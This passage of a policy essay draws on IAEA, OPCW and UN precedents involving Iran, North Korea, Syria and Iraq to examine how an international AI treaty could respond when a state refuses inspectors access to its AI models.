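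| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | Keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted (failed) | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | Renew the panel monitoring the Iran sanctions (vetoed) | 11 | 2 | 2 |

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. IAEA inspectors soon found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, one beyond the routine visits, of two sites at Yongbyon that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying these were military sites unrelated to its nuclear program. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal.

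China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council responded only with an appeal. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. That deal put off the disputed inspection for years, and it never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

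For years, Iran had failed to answer the IAEA's questions about undeclared nuclear material. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates the board's finding to 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. On 2 July, Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By then the inspectors had lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

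UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 because of an unusual rule in the 2015 nuclear deal. If a participant complained that Iran had broken the deal, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, because it needed no vote, and they could not gather nine votes to prevent it.

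In November 2025 the agency's head reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites. On 10 June the board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). Iran's atomic energy chief answered in August that nobody could inspect the damaged sites until a procedure for wartime inspections was approved (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026).

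The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The phrase echoes the law of state responsibility, which excuses a state for as long as an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. Britain, France, Germany and the United States replied that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. In their statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they also complained that Iran had not disclosed the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Bomb damage does not easily explain that omission, though a government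 at war may fear that any location it discloses will become a target.

Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the restored sanctions. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes Russia's argument that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Council therefore had nothing to discuss. The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October, and the IAEA's head again asked for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

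By late November, Iran had still not agreed to full inspections and was considering leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chair of its parliament's national security committee said members would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the country's leaders decided to leave (Парламентская газета, *Fars*, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

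An AI treaty could copy the automatic sanctions in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Its members might share chips or advanced models for a year at a time, and a country that refused inspectors would lose its share unless a majority voted to continue it. The country's allies would then have to win a vote to keep its share, instead of blocking a vote to end it. Drafters should also expect a refusing state to threaten to withdraw, and could require any state that leaves to return the chips it received or stay open to inspection for some years.

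### A challenge inspection nobody has requested

The challenge inspection is a stronger tool on paper. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask the OPCW to carry one out in another member's territory. A worried state can also ask the OPCW's Executive Council for clarification, and then request a special session of all members if 60 days pass without an answer, but the state can demand an inspection without taking either step first.

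The request must identify the site and the suspected violation. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of the 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that most of the council's important decisions need only two thirds.

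The inspected state can still delay inspectors for up to 108 hours after they reach the country before letting them into the site, although they can watch the exits in the meantime. This delay may be acceptable for a chemical plant, which is hard to clean in four days, but it would be much too long for an AI laboratory, where staff could delete a model or copy it elsewhere in an afternoon.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, despite obvious occasions to do so. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection might have produced evidence that other governments accepted, though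 the OPCW was already sending a fact-finding team to Douma under a different procedure.

Governments have several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. They may have to reveal intelligence to justify the request, and an inspection that finds nothing could make a guilty state look innocent. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Milder methods have often been enough. Trapp reports that the OPCW settled many early problems through informal clarification, technical help and deadlines.

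The unused power may deter some violations, but there is no good way to measure that. An AI treaty should not require rival governments to accuse each other before anyone can inspect a suspicious model. Its evaluator could have the right to start an inspection itself, as the IAEA can. It might still rarely use that right. The IAEA is not known to have demanded another special inspection against a state's wishes since North Korea refused one in 1993.

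### What other states can lawfully do

Other states' responses to a refusal work better against a small country than against the United States or China, which are home to most of the leading AI developers and hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

| Reply | What it can achieve | Weakness against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the evaluator's governing board | An official finding that the state broke the treaty | Each would probably have a seat on the board and allies who vote with it |
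| Referral to the Security Council | Sanctions that bind every UN member | Each can veto them |
| Suspension of treaty benefits | Loss of votes, shared research or technology | Each contributes more technology than it receives |
| Countermeasures | Pressure through acts that would normally be unlawful | Each can retaliate with chips, cloud services or minerals |
| Trade limits | Lost sales for the state's developers | Customers elsewhere lose the best models |

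A board also takes time to reach a finding, and its members may hesitate to act on it. The IAEA's rules required its board to report Iran to the Security Council after the 2025 finding. The four Western governments described the 15-month wait as "patience and prudence". Waiting may have been sensible diplomacy, but a delay of that length would be far too long for frontier models.

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself even after a court has ruled against it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly now meets after every veto, as it did over Iran on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this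 time on Iran*, 2026). The Assembly can embarrass the country that cast the veto, but it cannot impose binding sanctions.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used the third reply in 2021, when they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Syria lost little besides prestige. A suspended state would lose more under an AI treaty that gave its members early warnings about dangerous models or help in defending against them. The United States, for example, would miss Chinese warnings more than a vote.

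Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force, and the state using them must normally first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. The law is unsettled on how far a state can use them over a breach that does not injure it. The International Law Commission treats every other party to a treaty as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all, and gives disarmament treaties as an example. An AI treaty should state expressly that refusing inspectors injures every other member.

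Smaller economies have sometimes put pressure on the United States by threatening trade retaliation. In 2009 WTO arbitrators let Brazil retaliate against unlawful American cotton subsidies, in part by suspending American intellectual property rights. The United States agreed to pay $147 million a year to hold off the retaliation. If a state refused an inspection, a group of countries could similarly threaten to suspend its developers' copyrights and patents. However, Brazil could rely on a binding ruling, and the United States has since disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking new judges. It could disable an AI tribunal the same way unless the treaty allowed judges to be appointed without its consent.

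Trade limits are the most practical of the five if they apply to the product and not to the whole country. States could bar a model from their markets until the evaluator had tested it, regardless of who was to blame for the missing test. This would protect buyers without a Security Council vote or a finding that the home state had acted in bad faith, but it would not force the developer to allow inspection or affect a model used only internally. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some grounds for optimism. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and American companies supported ratification partly because they feared losing those sales.

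Governments can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending joint research or refusing to buy from the state's developers. Military attack is not a lawful response, because the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. In Iran, military strikes also left inspectors knowing less about the country's uranium than before.

### Whether refusal is evidence of a violation

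A state that refuses inspectors withholds the evidence that would show whether it has broken the treaty. If nobody may draw a conclusion from the refusal, a guilty state should always refuse, because it would then be penalized only for obstruction and not for the violation it hid. A presumption of guilt removes that advantage and gives an innocent state a strong reason to admit inspectors.

International law gives some support both for and against drawing inferences when a state controls or withholds evidence, and *Corfu Channel* (1949) contains some of each. Britain sued Albania over mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. Because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders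 on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it.

Iraq is the best-known example of why refusing inspection shouldn't be presumed to mean that a state is hiding violations. Its government obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s, and many officials abroad inferred that it still had chemical and biological weapons. That inference helped to justify the 2003 invasion, but an American-led search afterwards found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein had apparently wanted Iran to think he might have them.

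A government could also have innocent reasons for keeping evaluators away from a model. It might fear that a foreign tester would steal the weights or discover how its army uses them. It might want to test the model first, as when the White House asked developers to delay British tests of American models. Such a refusal is very weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The developer may not even have wanted to refuse, so a presumption of danger could label a company reckless for obeying its own government.

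Iran also objects to being blamed for the loss of monitoring. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Najafi argues that this means blaming the victim of the attacks. The argument has some force for the bombed sites, but it does not explain the unanswered questions that led to the board's finding, which came before the first strike.

The IAEA's inspection agreements avoid much of this argument. The board can act if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, even without proof that any is missing. An AI treaty could adopt the same test. If a state refused inspection, the evaluator would report that it could not verify the model's safety, and members could keep the model off their markets on that ground alone.

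The board should need more than a refusal to find that the state had hidden a violation. The state's response to alternatives would be useful evidence. If it turned down one inspector but accepted another, it was probably worried about spying. If it rejected every tester, as well as a sealed environment and a test at its own laboratory, concern for secrets would be a much less convincing explanation. The board would still need other evidence, such as chip purchases or electricity use that did not match the models the state had declared.
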